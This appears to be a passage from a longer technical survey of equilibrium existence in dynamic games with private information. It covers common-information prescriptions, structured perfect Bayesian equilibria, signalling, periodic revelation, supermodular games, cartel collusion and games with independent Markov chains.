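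Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, analyse a game with private costs. In each round, two players decide simultaneously whether to contribute to a public good, and each gets 1 if at least one of them contributes. Contributing costs a player 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 1.2 with probability 0.1, and only that player knows which. Both players see who contributed.

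### Common information and prescriptions

Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, show how to turn some games with secrets into games without them. In the public-goods game, the method works as follows.

1. Split what each player knows into common information, which is the record of past contributions, and private information, which is the player's own cost.
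2. Give each player an imaginary adviser who sees only the common information. The adviser picks a prescription, such as "contribute if your cost is 0.2, otherwise don't", and the player applies it to the private information.
3. Compute the probability distribution of the state and of everyone's private information, given the common information. This public belief $\pi$ is the new state.
4. Solve the advisers' game backwards from the last round.

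The second step loses nothing. A strategy specifies what to do for each combination of common and private information, so fixing the common information leaves a prescription. Nayyar and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of the players' game corresponds to an equilibrium of the advisers' game, and vice versa. In the advisers' game, all the advisers have the same information.

In the last round, each belief $\pi$ defines a one-shot game in which chance draws the types from $\pi$. An equilibrium of that game gives the prescriptions for $\pi$ and each player's expected payoff $V_i(\pi)$. In the round before, the players face another one-shot game, where each player's payoff is the current payoff plus $V_i$ at the next belief. The same step repeats back to the first round.

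### When beliefs don't depend on strategies

The backward steps need a rule for how the belief moves. In general, the next belief depends on the prescriptions in use as well as on the new public information $z$. Nayyar and colleagues assume that it depends only on $z$:

$$\pi_{t+1}=F_t(\pi_t,z_{t+1}).$$

Put differently, any two strategy profiles that could have produced the same public record must lead to the same belief.

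The public-goods game meets this assumption if players get new random costs every round, because each player then has a high cost in the next round with probability 0.1, whatever the players did before. The assumption fails if players keep their first-round costs for the whole game, because the probability that a player who hasn't contributed has a high cost then depends on how often low-cost players contribute.

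The assumption also holds if all private information becomes public after one round, and Nayyar and colleagues solve a two-round example of this. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 sees it, while player 2 gets a signal that is correct with probability 2/3. After the round, both learn the state, the signal and both actions. If the actions differed, the next state is 0 with probability 2/5. If they matched, that probability is 1/4 when the state was 0 and 1/2 when it was 1. The public belief can therefore take only three values in the second round.

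The players in this example minimise costs. In the last round, both players choosing action 1 whatever they have seen is an equilibrium. Player 2 then expects a cost of 0, and player 1 expects a cost equal to the probability that the state is 1, which is 0.75, 0.5 or 0.6. Adding these expected costs to the first round's costs gives a new one-shot game, in which each player choosing the opposite of what it sees is an equilibrium. In state 0, for instance, player 1 expects a total cost of 0.70 from choosing 1 and 0.98 from choosing 0.

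For any given belief, the players face a finite one-shot game with fixed payoffs, which always has an equilibrium if they can randomise. Nayyar and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, every finite game with a last round has an equilibrium in which players use only the public belief and their private information. The method also greatly reduces computation, because the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds, while the number of one-shot games grows at most exponentially.

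Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues (2014), in *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, extend the common-information method to games with linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and quadratic costs. Under some conditions, exactly one common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium exists, and they compute it from linear equations. They also give an example with other Nash equilibria that the method misses.

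Nayyar and colleagues point out that the assumption can fail even when players share all their information after a delay of two or more rounds. It can also fail in many situations where actions are public and a player has a lasting secret, such as a firm's costs or a seller's quality.

### Signalling with two types

Now suppose that chance draws each cost once and the game lasts two rounds. Player 2 doesn't contribute in the first round. If a low-cost player 2 would have contributed with probability $e$ and a high-cost one never would, Bayes' rule gives

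$$\Pr(\text{high cost}\mid\text{no contribution})=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\,(1-e)}.$$

| Probability $e$ that a low-cost player 2 contributes | Probability that player 2 doesn't contribute | Belief afterwards that the cost is high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

As in the entry game, the belief depends on the strategy that produced the action. In the last row, player 1 becomes certain that player 2 won't contribute in the second round either, because a high-cost player would lose 0.2 by contributing then.

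Economists call it signalling when a player's action depends on private information and other players use what the action reveals. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, explain that signalling can occur when the information will matter later to the player who holds it or to others. If the information won't matter to anyone after the current round, for example because costs are redrawn, players have nothing to signal.

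Vasal and colleagues find an equilibrium of the two-round game in which player 1 never contributes in the first round and player 2 contributes exactly when its cost is low. If a low-cost player 2 contributes, it earns 0.8 in the first round and reveals its cost. In the second round, the low-cost types of both players randomise, and player 2 expects another 0.8, for a total of 1.6. If it doesn't contribute, it earns 0 in the first round, since player 1 isn't contributing either. Player 1 then wrongly concludes that player 2's cost is high, and contributes in the second round if its own cost is low, which has probability 0.9. Player 2 therefore expects a total of 0.9. By hiding its low cost, player 2 gains 0.1 in the second round but loses 0.8 in the first. If the second round counted more than eight times as much as the first, player 2 would prefer to hide its cost, and this would no longer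 be an equilibrium.

Player 1 doesn't contribute in the first round because a low-cost player 1 expects 0.9 from relying on player 2 and only 0.8 from contributing. That choice also depends on what player 2 would believe if player 1 did contribute. Contributing has probability 0 in the equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine that belief. Vasal and colleagues leave the belief unchanged after such actions and note that a different convention can produce different equilibria.

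In a second equilibrium the roles are reversed. In a third, which is symmetric, each low-cost player contributes with probability 0.74, as in the middle row of the table. The same first-round action means something different in each of the three equilibria.

### Equilibria based on a public belief

Signalling breaks the backward solution. Nayyar and colleagues explain that an adviser can't update the belief without knowing the other adviser's prescriptions, which are never made public. If adviser 2 deviates, adviser 1 keeps updating with the old prescriptions, and its belief is wrong. Adviser 2 knows the correct belief and can work out adviser 1's wrong one. Its best plan may depend on both, so the public belief alone no longer serves as a state.

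Ouyang and colleagues and Vasal and colleagues both make the beliefs part of the equilibrium. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply after every history, given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Both groups look for perfect Bayesian equilibria in which a player's action depends only on its current private state and the public belief. Ouyang and colleagues call them common-information-based perfect Bayesian equilibria, and Vasal and colleagues call them structured perfect Bayesian equilibria.

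Both groups assume that each player sees its own private state, and that these states evolve independently given the public actions. These assumptions make a deviation manageable. A low-cost player 2 who secretly chooses not to contribute still knows its own cost and has correct beliefs about player 1, because those beliefs come from player 1's actions. The public belief about player 2 is now wrong, but player 2 can calculate it, and it determines how player 1 will behave. Player 2 therefore faces a Markov decision process whose state consists of its own cost and the public belief.

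Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s private state, $\gamma_i(a_i\mid x_i)$ its prescription and $Q_i$ the transition kernel of its private state. The belief about player $i$ moves in two steps. Bayes' rule first reweights each possible private state $k$ by how likely a player in that state was to take the observed action:

$$\hat\pi_i(k)=\frac{\gamma_i(a_i\mid k)\,\pi_i(k)}{\sum_{l}\gamma_i(a_i\mid l)\,\pi_i(l)}.$$

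The transition kernel then carries the result forward to the next round:

$$F_i(\pi_i,\gamma_i,a)(k')=\sum_{k}\hat\pi_i(k)\,Q_i(k'\mid k,a).$$

Working back from the last round, Vasal and colleagues look, for every belief $\pi$, for prescriptions $\tilde\gamma$ that satisfy

$$\tilde\gamma_i(\cdot\mid x_i)\in\arg\max_{\gamma_i(\cdot\mid x_i)}\mathbb E\Big[r_i(x,a)+V_i\big(F(\pi,\tilde\gamma,a),x_i'\big)\,\Big|\,x_i\Big],$$

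where $V_i$ is the value of the remaining rounds. Player $i$ chooses $\gamma_i$, but the next belief uses $\tilde\gamma_i$. That is, other players read a deviator's action as if the deviator were following the equilibrium. The prescription that solves the problem therefore also appears inside it, which makes this a fixed-point problem and not just a maximisation.

Once the prescriptions are known for every belief, a forward pass starts from the prior, applies the prescription for the current belief, and updates the belief after each action. Vasal and colleagues prove that the result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even if deviators can use their entire history, and that this method can find every structured equilibrium. They also show that structured strategies can achieve any payoffs that general strategies can. But converting an equilibrium into structured strategies may not produce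 another equilibrium, because each player's new strategy depends on every player's original strategy.

### Existence with a last round

Every finite game with a last round has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it may not have one in which each player's actions depend only on the public belief and that player's private state. In such an equilibrium, a player with a given private state must act the same way after any two public histories that lead to the same belief. Many equilibria don't have this property. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, players may punish a past defection even though it gives them no information about the future.

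The standard existence proof also fails because payoffs can jump. Ouyang and colleagues study two transmitters that share a channel for two rounds, each with room for one packet. Each starts with a packet with probability 0.5, and a new packet arrives at each with probability 0.5 per round. A transmitter loses 2 if it has to drop a packet because its buffer is full. Both get 1 if exactly one of them transmits, and their packets collide if both transmit.

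Suppose transmitter 2 sends successfully in the first round while transmitter 1 stays silent. If transmitter 1 never sends in the first round, transmitter 2 learns nothing from the silence, and the probability that transmitter 1 has a packet in the second round is 0.75. If transmitter 1 always sends when it has a packet, transmitter 2 can infer that it had none, and the probability is 0.5. If transmitter 1 sends a waiting packet half the time, the probability is exactly 2/3. In the second-round equilibrium that Ouyang and colleagues select, transmitter 2 leaves the channel free when this probability is at least 2/3. A transmitter 1 with a packet in the second round therefore has an expected payoff of 1 at or above that threshold and 0 just below it. An arbitrarily small change in the first-round strategy can change the later payoff by 1, so the set of best replies no longer has the closed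 graph that Kakutani's theorem requires.

When beliefs don't depend on strategies, such jumps can't occur, because changing a prescription changes the probabilities of the next beliefs but not the beliefs themselves.

Ouyang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in games where actions don't affect the private states and a player's own private state doesn't affect its payoff. One example is cheap talk where an expert sends messages about facts, and neither the messages nor the facts directly affect the expert's payoff. In the equilibrium they construct, players ignore their private information and nobody infers anything from their actions. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) extends this result to games between teams. It covers only equilibria without signalling, which are of little help with the public-goods game, where a player's own cost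 affects its payoff.

For two players with two fixed types and two actions each, Vasal and colleagues give a condition that allows signalling and under which the equilibria described above exist. Wherever the gain from choosing one action over the other jumps, the gain must either be 0 at that point or keep the same sign all around it. Their public-goods example violates this condition in the first round but still has these equilibria. They suggest searching case by case instead. Each type of each player chooses a given action with a probability that is 0, 1 or in between. These four probabilities give 81 cases, many of which require only checking signs.

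Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that an equilibrium based on the public belief always exists in their model. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) report in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* that the conjecture is false. The counterexample comes from the paper on games between teams.

However, Vasal (2020), in *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, offers a proof that structured equilibria always exist in games with a last round. This doesn't directly contradict Ouyang and colleagues' result, because their model also includes a public state and noisy public observations. But Vasal's proof has a gap. It applies a fixed-point theorem to the set of strategy profiles in which players act alike after histories that leave the same belief. The theorem needs a convex set, and this one isn't convex. Suppose that in one profile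 a low-cost player 2 contributes with probability 0.6 and a high-cost one with probability 0.4, and that in another profile these numbers are reversed. In both profiles, player 1 contributes next round only if player 2 has just contributed. Both profiles are in the set, since player 2's two actions leave different beliefs. In their average, both types of player 2 contribute half the time, so the two actions leave the same belief, but player 1 still treats them differently, which puts the average outside the set.

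Tang and colleagues study other summaries of a player's information, which can be computed without knowing anyone's strategy, such as the latest observation or the number of times a player has taken some action. For finite games with a last round, they give one set of conditions under which an equilibrium based on such summaries always exists, and another under which using the summaries doesn't rule out any payoffs that players could get in a Nash equilibrium with full information. It remains open whether any summary that depends on strategies, as the public belief does under signalling, can guarantee either result.

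### Existence without a last round

If the game never ends, there is no last round to work back from. When beliefs don't depend on strategies, the advisers are playing an ordinary stochastic game with beliefs as states. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) shows that the equilibria of this game still correspond to those of the players' game. Because the beliefs form a continuum and prescriptions grow longer as private information accumulates, the paper approximates the game using only recent history. Proving that an equilibrium exists is easier than computing one. Like the fishing fleets, the advisers can reach only countably many beliefs from a known starting point, and they have finitely many pure prescriptions at each, so the theorem for countably many states gives an equilibrium that is stationary in the public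 belief.

That theorem doesn't apply under signalling, because the transitions between beliefs depend on the equilibrium itself. Vasal and colleagues instead look for one value function and one rule for choosing prescriptions that satisfy

$$V_i(\pi,x_i)=\mathbb E\Big[r_i(x,a)+\gamma\,V_i\big(F(\pi,\tilde\gamma,a),x_i'\big)\,\Big|\,x_i\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ without a subscript is the discount factor and $\tilde\gamma$ solves the earlier fixed-point problem with $V_i$ multiplied by $\gamma$. They prove that any bounded solution gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, reduce the problem to a single fixed-point equation in the same way. The prescriptions are stationary in the public belief and the player's own type, although actions still vary with the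 public history because the belief does.

Neither group proves that a solution always exists. The contraction argument behind the Bellman equation doesn't apply, because the prescriptions come from a fixed point, not a maximisation. The sign condition takes the value function as given, but here that function is one of the unknowns. If the model allows a public state, no general existence theorem is possible. Adding a public clock, scaling up later payoffs to cancel the discounting, and setting payoffs to zero after the original last round turns the finite counterexample into an infinite-horizon one.

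Vasal and colleagues found numerical solutions for the public-goods game without a last round, using a grid of beliefs, for discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. As players become more patient, low-cost players hold back at more beliefs so that they appear to have high costs and the other player has to contribute. High-cost players sometimes contribute at a loss to get cooperation started. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.95, the players learned each other's types within a few rounds from almost any initial belief. A low-cost player earned between 0.865 and 0.894 per round. Two low-cost players could get 0.9 each by perfectly coordinating who contributes, and at most 0.81 each if they contributed independently with the same probability.

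## Which restrictions on private types bring a stationary equilibrium back?

No theorem guarantees an equilibrium based on the public belief when players signal and the game has no last round. Players have no reason to signal if every type becomes public after each round, or if each round's types are independent of earlier ones. Economists have used both restrictions to look for stationary equilibria.

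### Secrets that come out after a round

Listed companies know their own costs before their rivals do, but their annual accounts eventually reveal them. Ko (2024), in *Stationary Bayesian–Markov Equilibria in Bayesian Stochastic Games with Periodic Revelation*, builds a model around this delay. Each period runs as follows:

1. Everyone knows last period's types $s^-$ and actions $a^-$.
2. Chance draws the new types $s$ from a distribution $\tau(\cdot\mid s^-,a^-)$, and each player sees only its own type $s_i$.
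3. The players act simultaneously.
4. All types and actions become public, and the players receive their payoffs.

A player's belief about its rivals is then the conditional distribution of their types given $(s^-,a^-,s_i)$. Older history doesn't change this belief, and the player doesn't need to guess what strategies the rivals used. A stationary strategy in Ko's sense is a rule $\sigma_i(s^-,a^-,s_i)$ that maps last period's types and actions and the player's current type to a mix of actions.

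Ko's main example is a duopoly in which two firms choose how much to produce without knowing each other's costs. In a simplified version, the price is 10 minus total output, and costs lie between 2 and 6 and don't depend on past output. If last year's accounts lead everyone to expect each firm's cost to be 4, each firm's expected output is 2, and a firm whose cost turns out to be 2 produces 3. If the accounts instead raise only its rival's expected cost, to 5, the same firm expects the rival to produce 1.33 and so produces 3.33. It gains nothing by producing less to make its cost look higher, since the next accounts will reveal its cost anyway. In Ko's version, output also affects the distribution of next year's costs, which each firm must also consider.

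If there are finitely many types and actions, a stationary equilibrium exists by Fink's argument. With two firms, two cost levels and two output levels, each firm's strategy consists of 32 probabilities, one for each combination of the four pairs of past costs, four pairs of past outputs and two current costs. Against a rival's stationary strategy, a firm faces a Markov decision process with state $(s^-,a^-,s_i)$, and the fixed-point theorem applies as before.

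Ko's theorem covers games with a continuum of types. It assumes compact action sets, payoffs that are bounded and continuous in the actions, and new types that have a density relative to a fixed distribution under which they are independent. It also requires beliefs to vary regularly with a player's own type. Ko concludes that every such game has a stationary equilibrium. This would be surprising, because the publicly known $s^-$ already takes a continuum of values, and Levy and McLennan give an example of a game with a continuum of public states and no stationary equilibrium. Ko argues that private information supplies the convexity that earlier proofs got from a public random number or from noise.

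The proof starts from a guess $v$ of what the rest of the game is worth to each player. For each $(s^-,a^-)$, this gives a one-shot game with private types. For each full list of types $s$, Ko collects the payoffs that player $i$ could get in that game's equilibria, and averages them over the types that $i$ can't see. Averaging over a continuum of types makes the set of averages convex. If we assign some of the rival's types an equilibrium where $i$ gets 2 and the others one where $i$ gets 1, the average can be anything in between. A fixed-point theorem then gives a payoff function $w$, from which Ko recovers a rule $f(s^-,a^-,s)$ for how everyone plays.

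Three steps in this argument look doubtful. The doubts come from working through the proof, not from a published critique.

Ko forms a convex set of payoffs for each player separately and then allows every combination of payoffs from these sets. Suppose the two friends choosing between the opera and the match have types that don't affect anything. Friend 1 gets 2, 1 or 2/3 in the three equilibria, so averages of these payoffs fill the interval from 2/3 to 2. The same is true for friend 2. The allowed combinations therefore include (2, 2), although the friends' payoffs never add up to more than 3. If the fixed point is a combination like this, no strategy profile yields it.

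The rule $f$ depends on every player's current type, but a player's strategy can depend only on their own. The friends would each average 1.5 if they went to the opera when friend 2's type is below 1/2 and to the match otherwise, but friend 1 doesn't see friend 2's type. If their types are independent and each friend uses only their own, their payoffs add up to 3 times the probability that they meet. The total reaches 3 only if both go to the same fixed place every time, which gives (2, 1) or (1, 2). A public random number solves this because both friends see it. Ko points to Robert Aumann's result that the play of Bayesian players is a correlated equilibrium, with their beliefs as the randomising device. But such a device can coordinate the players only as far as their types are correlated.

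To compute an equilibrium, Ko repeatedly replaces a guess $v$ with the result of a maximisation and states that this map is a contraction. That is true for one player, but with several players each step has to find an equilibrium, which can disappear after a small change in $v$. Suppose two partners can each invest or shirk, and the partnership continues only if both invest. Continuing is worth $v$ to each partner next period, or $0.9v$ today. A partner who shirks while the other invests gets 0.9, the one who invests alone loses 1, and both get 0 if both shirk. At $v=1$, both investing is an equilibrium worth 0.9 to each. At $v=0.99$, it is worth only 0.891, so each partner prefers to shirk and the only equilibrium gives both 0. Two guesses that differ by 0.01 can therefore lead to values that differ by 0.9, so the map is not a contraction.

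The first two problems leave the existence theorem without a complete proof when types form a continuum, though they don't show that the theorem is false. The third problem affects only the computation.

Ko also extends the model to accounts that arrive $K$ periods late, treating everything a player has privately seen since the last published period as its type. With a delay of two years or more, beliefs can depend on strategies again, as Nayyar and colleagues noted. Firm 2 chose last year's output, which is still hidden, using accounts one year older than the latest ones. If output affects later costs, firm 1 can predict firm 2's cost better by also using those older accounts. Ko avoids this by assuming that beliefs depend only on the most recently revealed types and actions.

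### Types drawn afresh each period

If each player's type is drawn independently every period from a fixed distribution, last period's types don't help predict the current ones. Ko notes that a stationary strategy then needs to depend only on the player's own type. If there is also a public state, the strategy needs to depend on that too.

Doraszelski and Satterthwaite (2010), in *Computable Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, use such types to get an equilibrium without randomisation. In their model, firms enter a market, invest and leave, and everyone sees how strong each firm is. Each firm in the market privately draws a scrap value, the amount it would get for its assets if it left, and each potential entrant privately draws a setup cost.

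Suppose two firms are in a market that is worth 10 to a firm that has it to itself and nothing to either if both stay. If both know that the scrap value is 4, there is no symmetric equilibrium without randomising. If both stay, each would rather leave for 4, and if both leave, each would rather stay for 10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each stays with probability 0.6, so staying is worth $10\times 0.4=4$, the same as leaving.

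Now let each firm privately draw its scrap value, with every number between 3 and 5 equally likely. A firm stays if its scrap value is below some threshold $x$, so its rival sees it stay with probability $(x-3)/2$. At the threshold, staying and leaving are worth the same:

$$10\Big(1-\frac{x-3}{2}\Big)=x .$$

This gives $x\approx 4.17$, and each firm stays with probability 0.58. Neither firm randomises, but each is uncertain what its rival will do. If the scrap value lies between 3.9 and 4.1, the probability of staying is 0.598, so the equilibrium approaches the randomised one as the range of private scrap values shrinks.

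The same idea works with many periods. A firm only cares how likely its rival is to stay in the market in each public state. If there are finitely many public states, a list of these probabilities for both firms is a point in a finite-dimensional cube. Given any such list, each firm has one best threshold in each state, and the threshold varies continuously with the list. The best replies therefore define a continuous map from the cube to itself, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and this fixed point is a stationary equilibrium. Investment needs an extra condition because a firm may have two equally good levels, and its best choice can then jump from one to the other. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite give conditions under which the best level is always unique.

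Fink's theorem already guarantees an equilibrium when firms have finitely many actions and scrap values are known, as long as firms can randomise. When scrap values are private, firms don't need to randomise. The argument for private values still relies on a finite number of public states, so it doesn't cover Levy's counterexamples, which have infinitely many.

### Actions that reinforce one another

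Games with a continuum of public states can have a stationary equilibrium if the players' actions reinforce one another. When two firms sell similar products, for instance, a price rise by one often makes a price rise more attractive to the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2012), in *Markov Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Supermodular Games*, combine this property with private types drawn each period. Their assumptions are these:

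- **Signals.** Everyone sees a public state $z$, and chance then draws the private types from a distribution $Q(\cdot\mid z)$, which may correlate them. The next public state can depend on the current types and actions, but the next types depend only on the new public state.
- **Payoffs.** Each player's payoff is continuous in the actions and rises with the other players' actions, and so does the player's gain from raising its own action. If an action has several parts, raising one must not make raising another less attractive.
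- **Transitions.** There is a worst public state, 0, in which all payoffs are 0 and the game stays for good. Higher actions raise the expected value of the future, whatever non-negative value the players attach to the other states, and the benefit of raising one action rises with the others.

Under the first assumption, a player who knows $z$ and its own type can learn nothing more about the others' current types from the past, so a stationary strategy depends only on those two variables.

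One way to find an equilibrium starts by giving every player the largest possible value of the future and the highest possible strategy. Each step then replaces each player's strategy with the largest best reply to the current values and strategies, and each player's value with the payoff from that reply. Nothing can rise at the first step, because everything started at the top. After that, lower values and lower strategies by the others lead each player to a lower largest best reply, so the values and strategies never rise, and at each state they approach a limit. By continuity, the limit is a stationary equilibrium. Starting from the bottom and using the smallest best replies gives an increasing sequence whose limit is also a stationary equilibrium. Every other stationary equilibrium stays between the two sequences at every step, so the two limits are the greatest and least equilibria.

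This proof needs neither convex sets nor the absolute continuity condition, and players never randomise. Levy's deterministic example violates the assumptions because a player who sees −1 wants to do the opposite of the next player.

*A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2014) applies a similar method to games without private types. One example is a partnership in which, each period, both partners see two numbers between 0 and 1, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and each decides whether to work. Partner 1 gets $s_1$ if both work, $s_1-0.8$ if it works alone, 0.2 if only partner 2 works and 0 if neither does. Partner 2's payoffs are the same with $s_2$. The partnership survives with probability $(s_1+s_2)/2$ if both work and a quarter of that if only one does, and it ends if neither does. If it survives, the next two numbers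 are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. The discount factor is 0.9.

No payoff exceeds 1, so the partnership can't be worth more than 10 to either partner. If we start from 10 and take the greatest equilibrium of the one-shot game at each step, the partnership's expected value before the numbers are drawn falls to 5.0, 2.7, 1.7 and eventually about 0.87. If we start from 0 and take the least equilibrium, it rises to 0.22, 0.30, 0.34 and eventually about 0.36. Both partners work in about 91% of states in the greatest equilibrium and about 39% in the least. If the partners expect little from the future, they work less, which in turn keeps the partnership's value low.

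The 2012 method is simpler because each step requires only best replies, not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. As a result, the steps no longer describe equilibria of games with a last round. Balbus and colleagues give no rate of convergence for this method. They prove that a change raises both the greatest and the least equilibrium if it makes higher actions more rewarding and also raises payoffs and the expected value of the future.

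Complementarity is a demanding assumption. In one example, firms invest in research that also lowers their rivals' costs, and the assumption holds when the spillover is more than half as large as the firm's own benefit. In another, firms learn by producing, and their products have to be complements, like printers and ink. Ko's duopoly violates the assumption because a firm wants to produce less when its rival produces more.

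### Types that persist and stay hidden

When types persist and never become public, economists have mostly abandoned strategies that depend only on a small fixed state. Cole and Kocherlakota (1998), in *Dynamic Games With Hidden Actions and Hidden States*, study games in which each player's actions are hidden and affect a state that only that player sees. They give an algorithm for finding the equilibria in which each player's strategy depends only on the whole public history and that player's current private state.

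*Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2004) uses the same restriction in a model of a cartel. Firms announce their costs, truthfully or not, and then set prices, which everyone sees. Each firm's cost follows a Markov process that its rivals never observe. A firm's strategy may depend on its current cost and on all past announcements, prices and limits on quantities sold, but not on its own past costs. The firm loses nothing by ignoring them, because they don't help it predict its future costs once it knows its current cost, and its rivals never saw them.

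Repeating the equilibrium of the one-shot game is an equilibrium of the multi-period game when firms' costs are drawn afresh each period, but not when costs persist. With persistent costs, a firm gains from raising its price so that its rivals think its costs are high and compete less aggressively later.

One way to restore a stationary equilibrium is for firms to charge the same price whatever their costs. Suppose two firms have permanent private costs of either 2 or 6, and customers pay up to 10. The firms share the market at a price of 10, so each period a low-cost firm earns 4 and a high-cost firm earns 2. If either firm deviates, a price war starts in which both charge 2 and share the market. After each period of the price war, they return to 10 with probability 1/2. Another deviation restarts the price war.

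At a discount factor of 2/3, a low-cost firm earns $4/(1-2/3)=12$ in total by cooperating. If it undercuts slightly, it earns 8 now and 6 in total from the price war that starts next period, so undercutting is worth $8+\tfrac23\cdot 6=12$ today. The low-cost firm therefore gains nothing by undercutting, and a high-cost firm would gain even less, so cooperation is an equilibrium. A high-cost firm loses 2 in each period of the price war, but its expected later profits exactly offset these losses, so it can't do better by refusing to take part.

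Prices reveal nothing about costs in this equilibrium, so beliefs never change, and each firm only needs to remember whether a price war is under way. But a high-cost firm serves half the market even when its rival could serve all of it at lower cost. Athey and Bagwell prove that sharing the market at the highest price is still the best that sufficiently patient firms can do if costs never change and their distribution is log-concave, as uniform and normal distributions are. When costs change often enough relative to the firms' patience, the cartel can do better if firms reveal their costs. In a model with two cost levels, it can even earn as much as if costs were public. A firm that has recently announced a low cost then gives up market share in periods when both firms' costs are the same, so the strategies have to depend on past announcements.

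Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, take the idea of revealing types further by studying equilibria in which players publicly and truthfully report their types at the start of each round. Truthful reports keep beliefs from growing, much as Ko's accounts do, but here each player needs an incentive to reveal its type. That incentive comes from future play, which is more or less favourable to a player depending on past reports and public signals, so strategies depend on more than current types. In a 2013 draft, Hörner and colleagues explain that they can still calculate part of the payoffs as if strategies depended only on the current state.

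They characterise a set of payoffs that very patient players can reach in such equilibria. They assume that types keep changing, so that any type can follow any other. If types are independent, each player's payoff depends only on its own type, and public signals are informative enough about deviations, then players can reach every efficient outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it to.

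These results don't guarantee that a truthful equilibrium exists. In an example from the draft, player 1 knows which of two equally likely states holds, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. In one state, player 1 wins 1 if player 1 chooses top and player 2 chooses left. In the other, player 1 wins 1 if player 1 chooses bottom and player 2 chooses right. Player 1 gets nothing otherwise. The state sometimes switches between rounds. If player 1 reports the state truthfully, player 2 picks the action that gives player 1 nothing. Player 1 can secure 1/4 per round by choosing actions and reports at random, so player 1 will not tell the truth in every round. Player 1's best strategy depends on player 2's belief about the state, which can take infinitely many values.

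## What if each player moves only its own hidden state?

A cartel member's rivals can infer something about its costs because they see its price. If players can't see one another's states or actions, and can't affect one another's states, then strategies that depend only on a player's own current state are again candidates for equilibrium. Whether they form an equilibrium in the full sense depends on what players can learn from their payoffs.

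In a game with independent chains, each player $i$ has its own finite sets of private states and actions. If player $i$ chooses $a_i$ in state $s_i$, its next state is $s_i'$ with probability $P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$, whatever the others do. The joint transition kernel is therefore a product:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i).$$

Players affect one another only through the payoffs $r_i(s,a)$, which can depend on everyone's states and actions. Each player wants a high average payoff. A stationary strategy $\sigma_i(a_i\mid s_i)$ uses only the player's own private state.

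The model comes from radio engineering. In *Constrained Stochastic Games in Wireless Networks*, Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues study mobiles that send packets to a shared access point. A mobile's private state is its queue length and channel quality. In each time slot it picks a power level and decides whether to accept new packets, while keeping its average power and average queue below fixed limits. More power strengthens its own signal but interferes with everyone else's.

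A mobile needs to watch its state even if it has the access point to itself and faces no limits, because sending over a bad channel achieves little and may leave the queue empty when the channel improves. In one example, where a packet arrives in one slot out of ten, always sending at full power gives a throughput of 0.25, and the best strategy gives 0.30. In another example, two selfish mobiles reach a combined throughput of 1.392 in equilibrium, compared with 1.397 when both try to maximise the total.

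*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) proves that games of this kind have a stationary equilibrium, under conditions on the chains and the constraints. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2022) drops the constraints and rewrites the model as a one-shot game, which gives a short proof that a stationary equilibrium exists.

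### From strategies to shares of time

For example, suppose two transmitters each have a buffer with room for one packet. An empty buffer fills with probability 1/2 by the next period. A transmitter with a full buffer either sends, which empties the buffer, or waits. A lone sender earns 1, two senders collide and lose 3 each, and a silent transmitter earns 0.

The one-shot game describes a stationary strategy by its occupancy measure, the long-run share of periods that the player spends in each pair of state and action:

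$$\rho_i(s_i,a_i)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_i^t=s_i,\;a_i^t=a_i).$$

If the players' states are independent in one period, they are independent in the next, because each player's action depends only on its own state and each new state depends only on that player's old state and action. So in every period the probability of a joint state is the product of the players' separate probabilities. Etesami also assumes that the chains forget where they started: under any stationary strategy, the gap between two distributions over a player's states shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each period. Each player's probabilities then settle down to its long-run shares, and the long-run joint distribution is the product of the occupancy measures. The average payoff is

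$$V_i(\rho)=\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\prod_{j}\rho_j(s_j,a_j).$$

The transmitters meet the assumption. If a transmitter with a full buffer sends with probability $\sigma$, its buffer will be full next period with probability 1/2 if it is empty now and $1-\sigma$ if it is full now. These probabilities differ by at most 1/2, so the gap between any two distributions over the buffer's state shrinks by at least half each period.

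Without such an assumption, the product formula can fail. If two players' states both alternate between 0 and 1, each player spends half its time in each state, but the two states either always match or never do. Under the formula, they would match half the time.

The argument also fails under discounting, because a best reply can depend on the date. If both transmitters start with full buffers and send whenever they can, they are certain to collide in the first period, and the chance that the rival's buffer is full changes over the early periods. These early periods affect a discounted payoff, but no finite number of them affects the average payoff.

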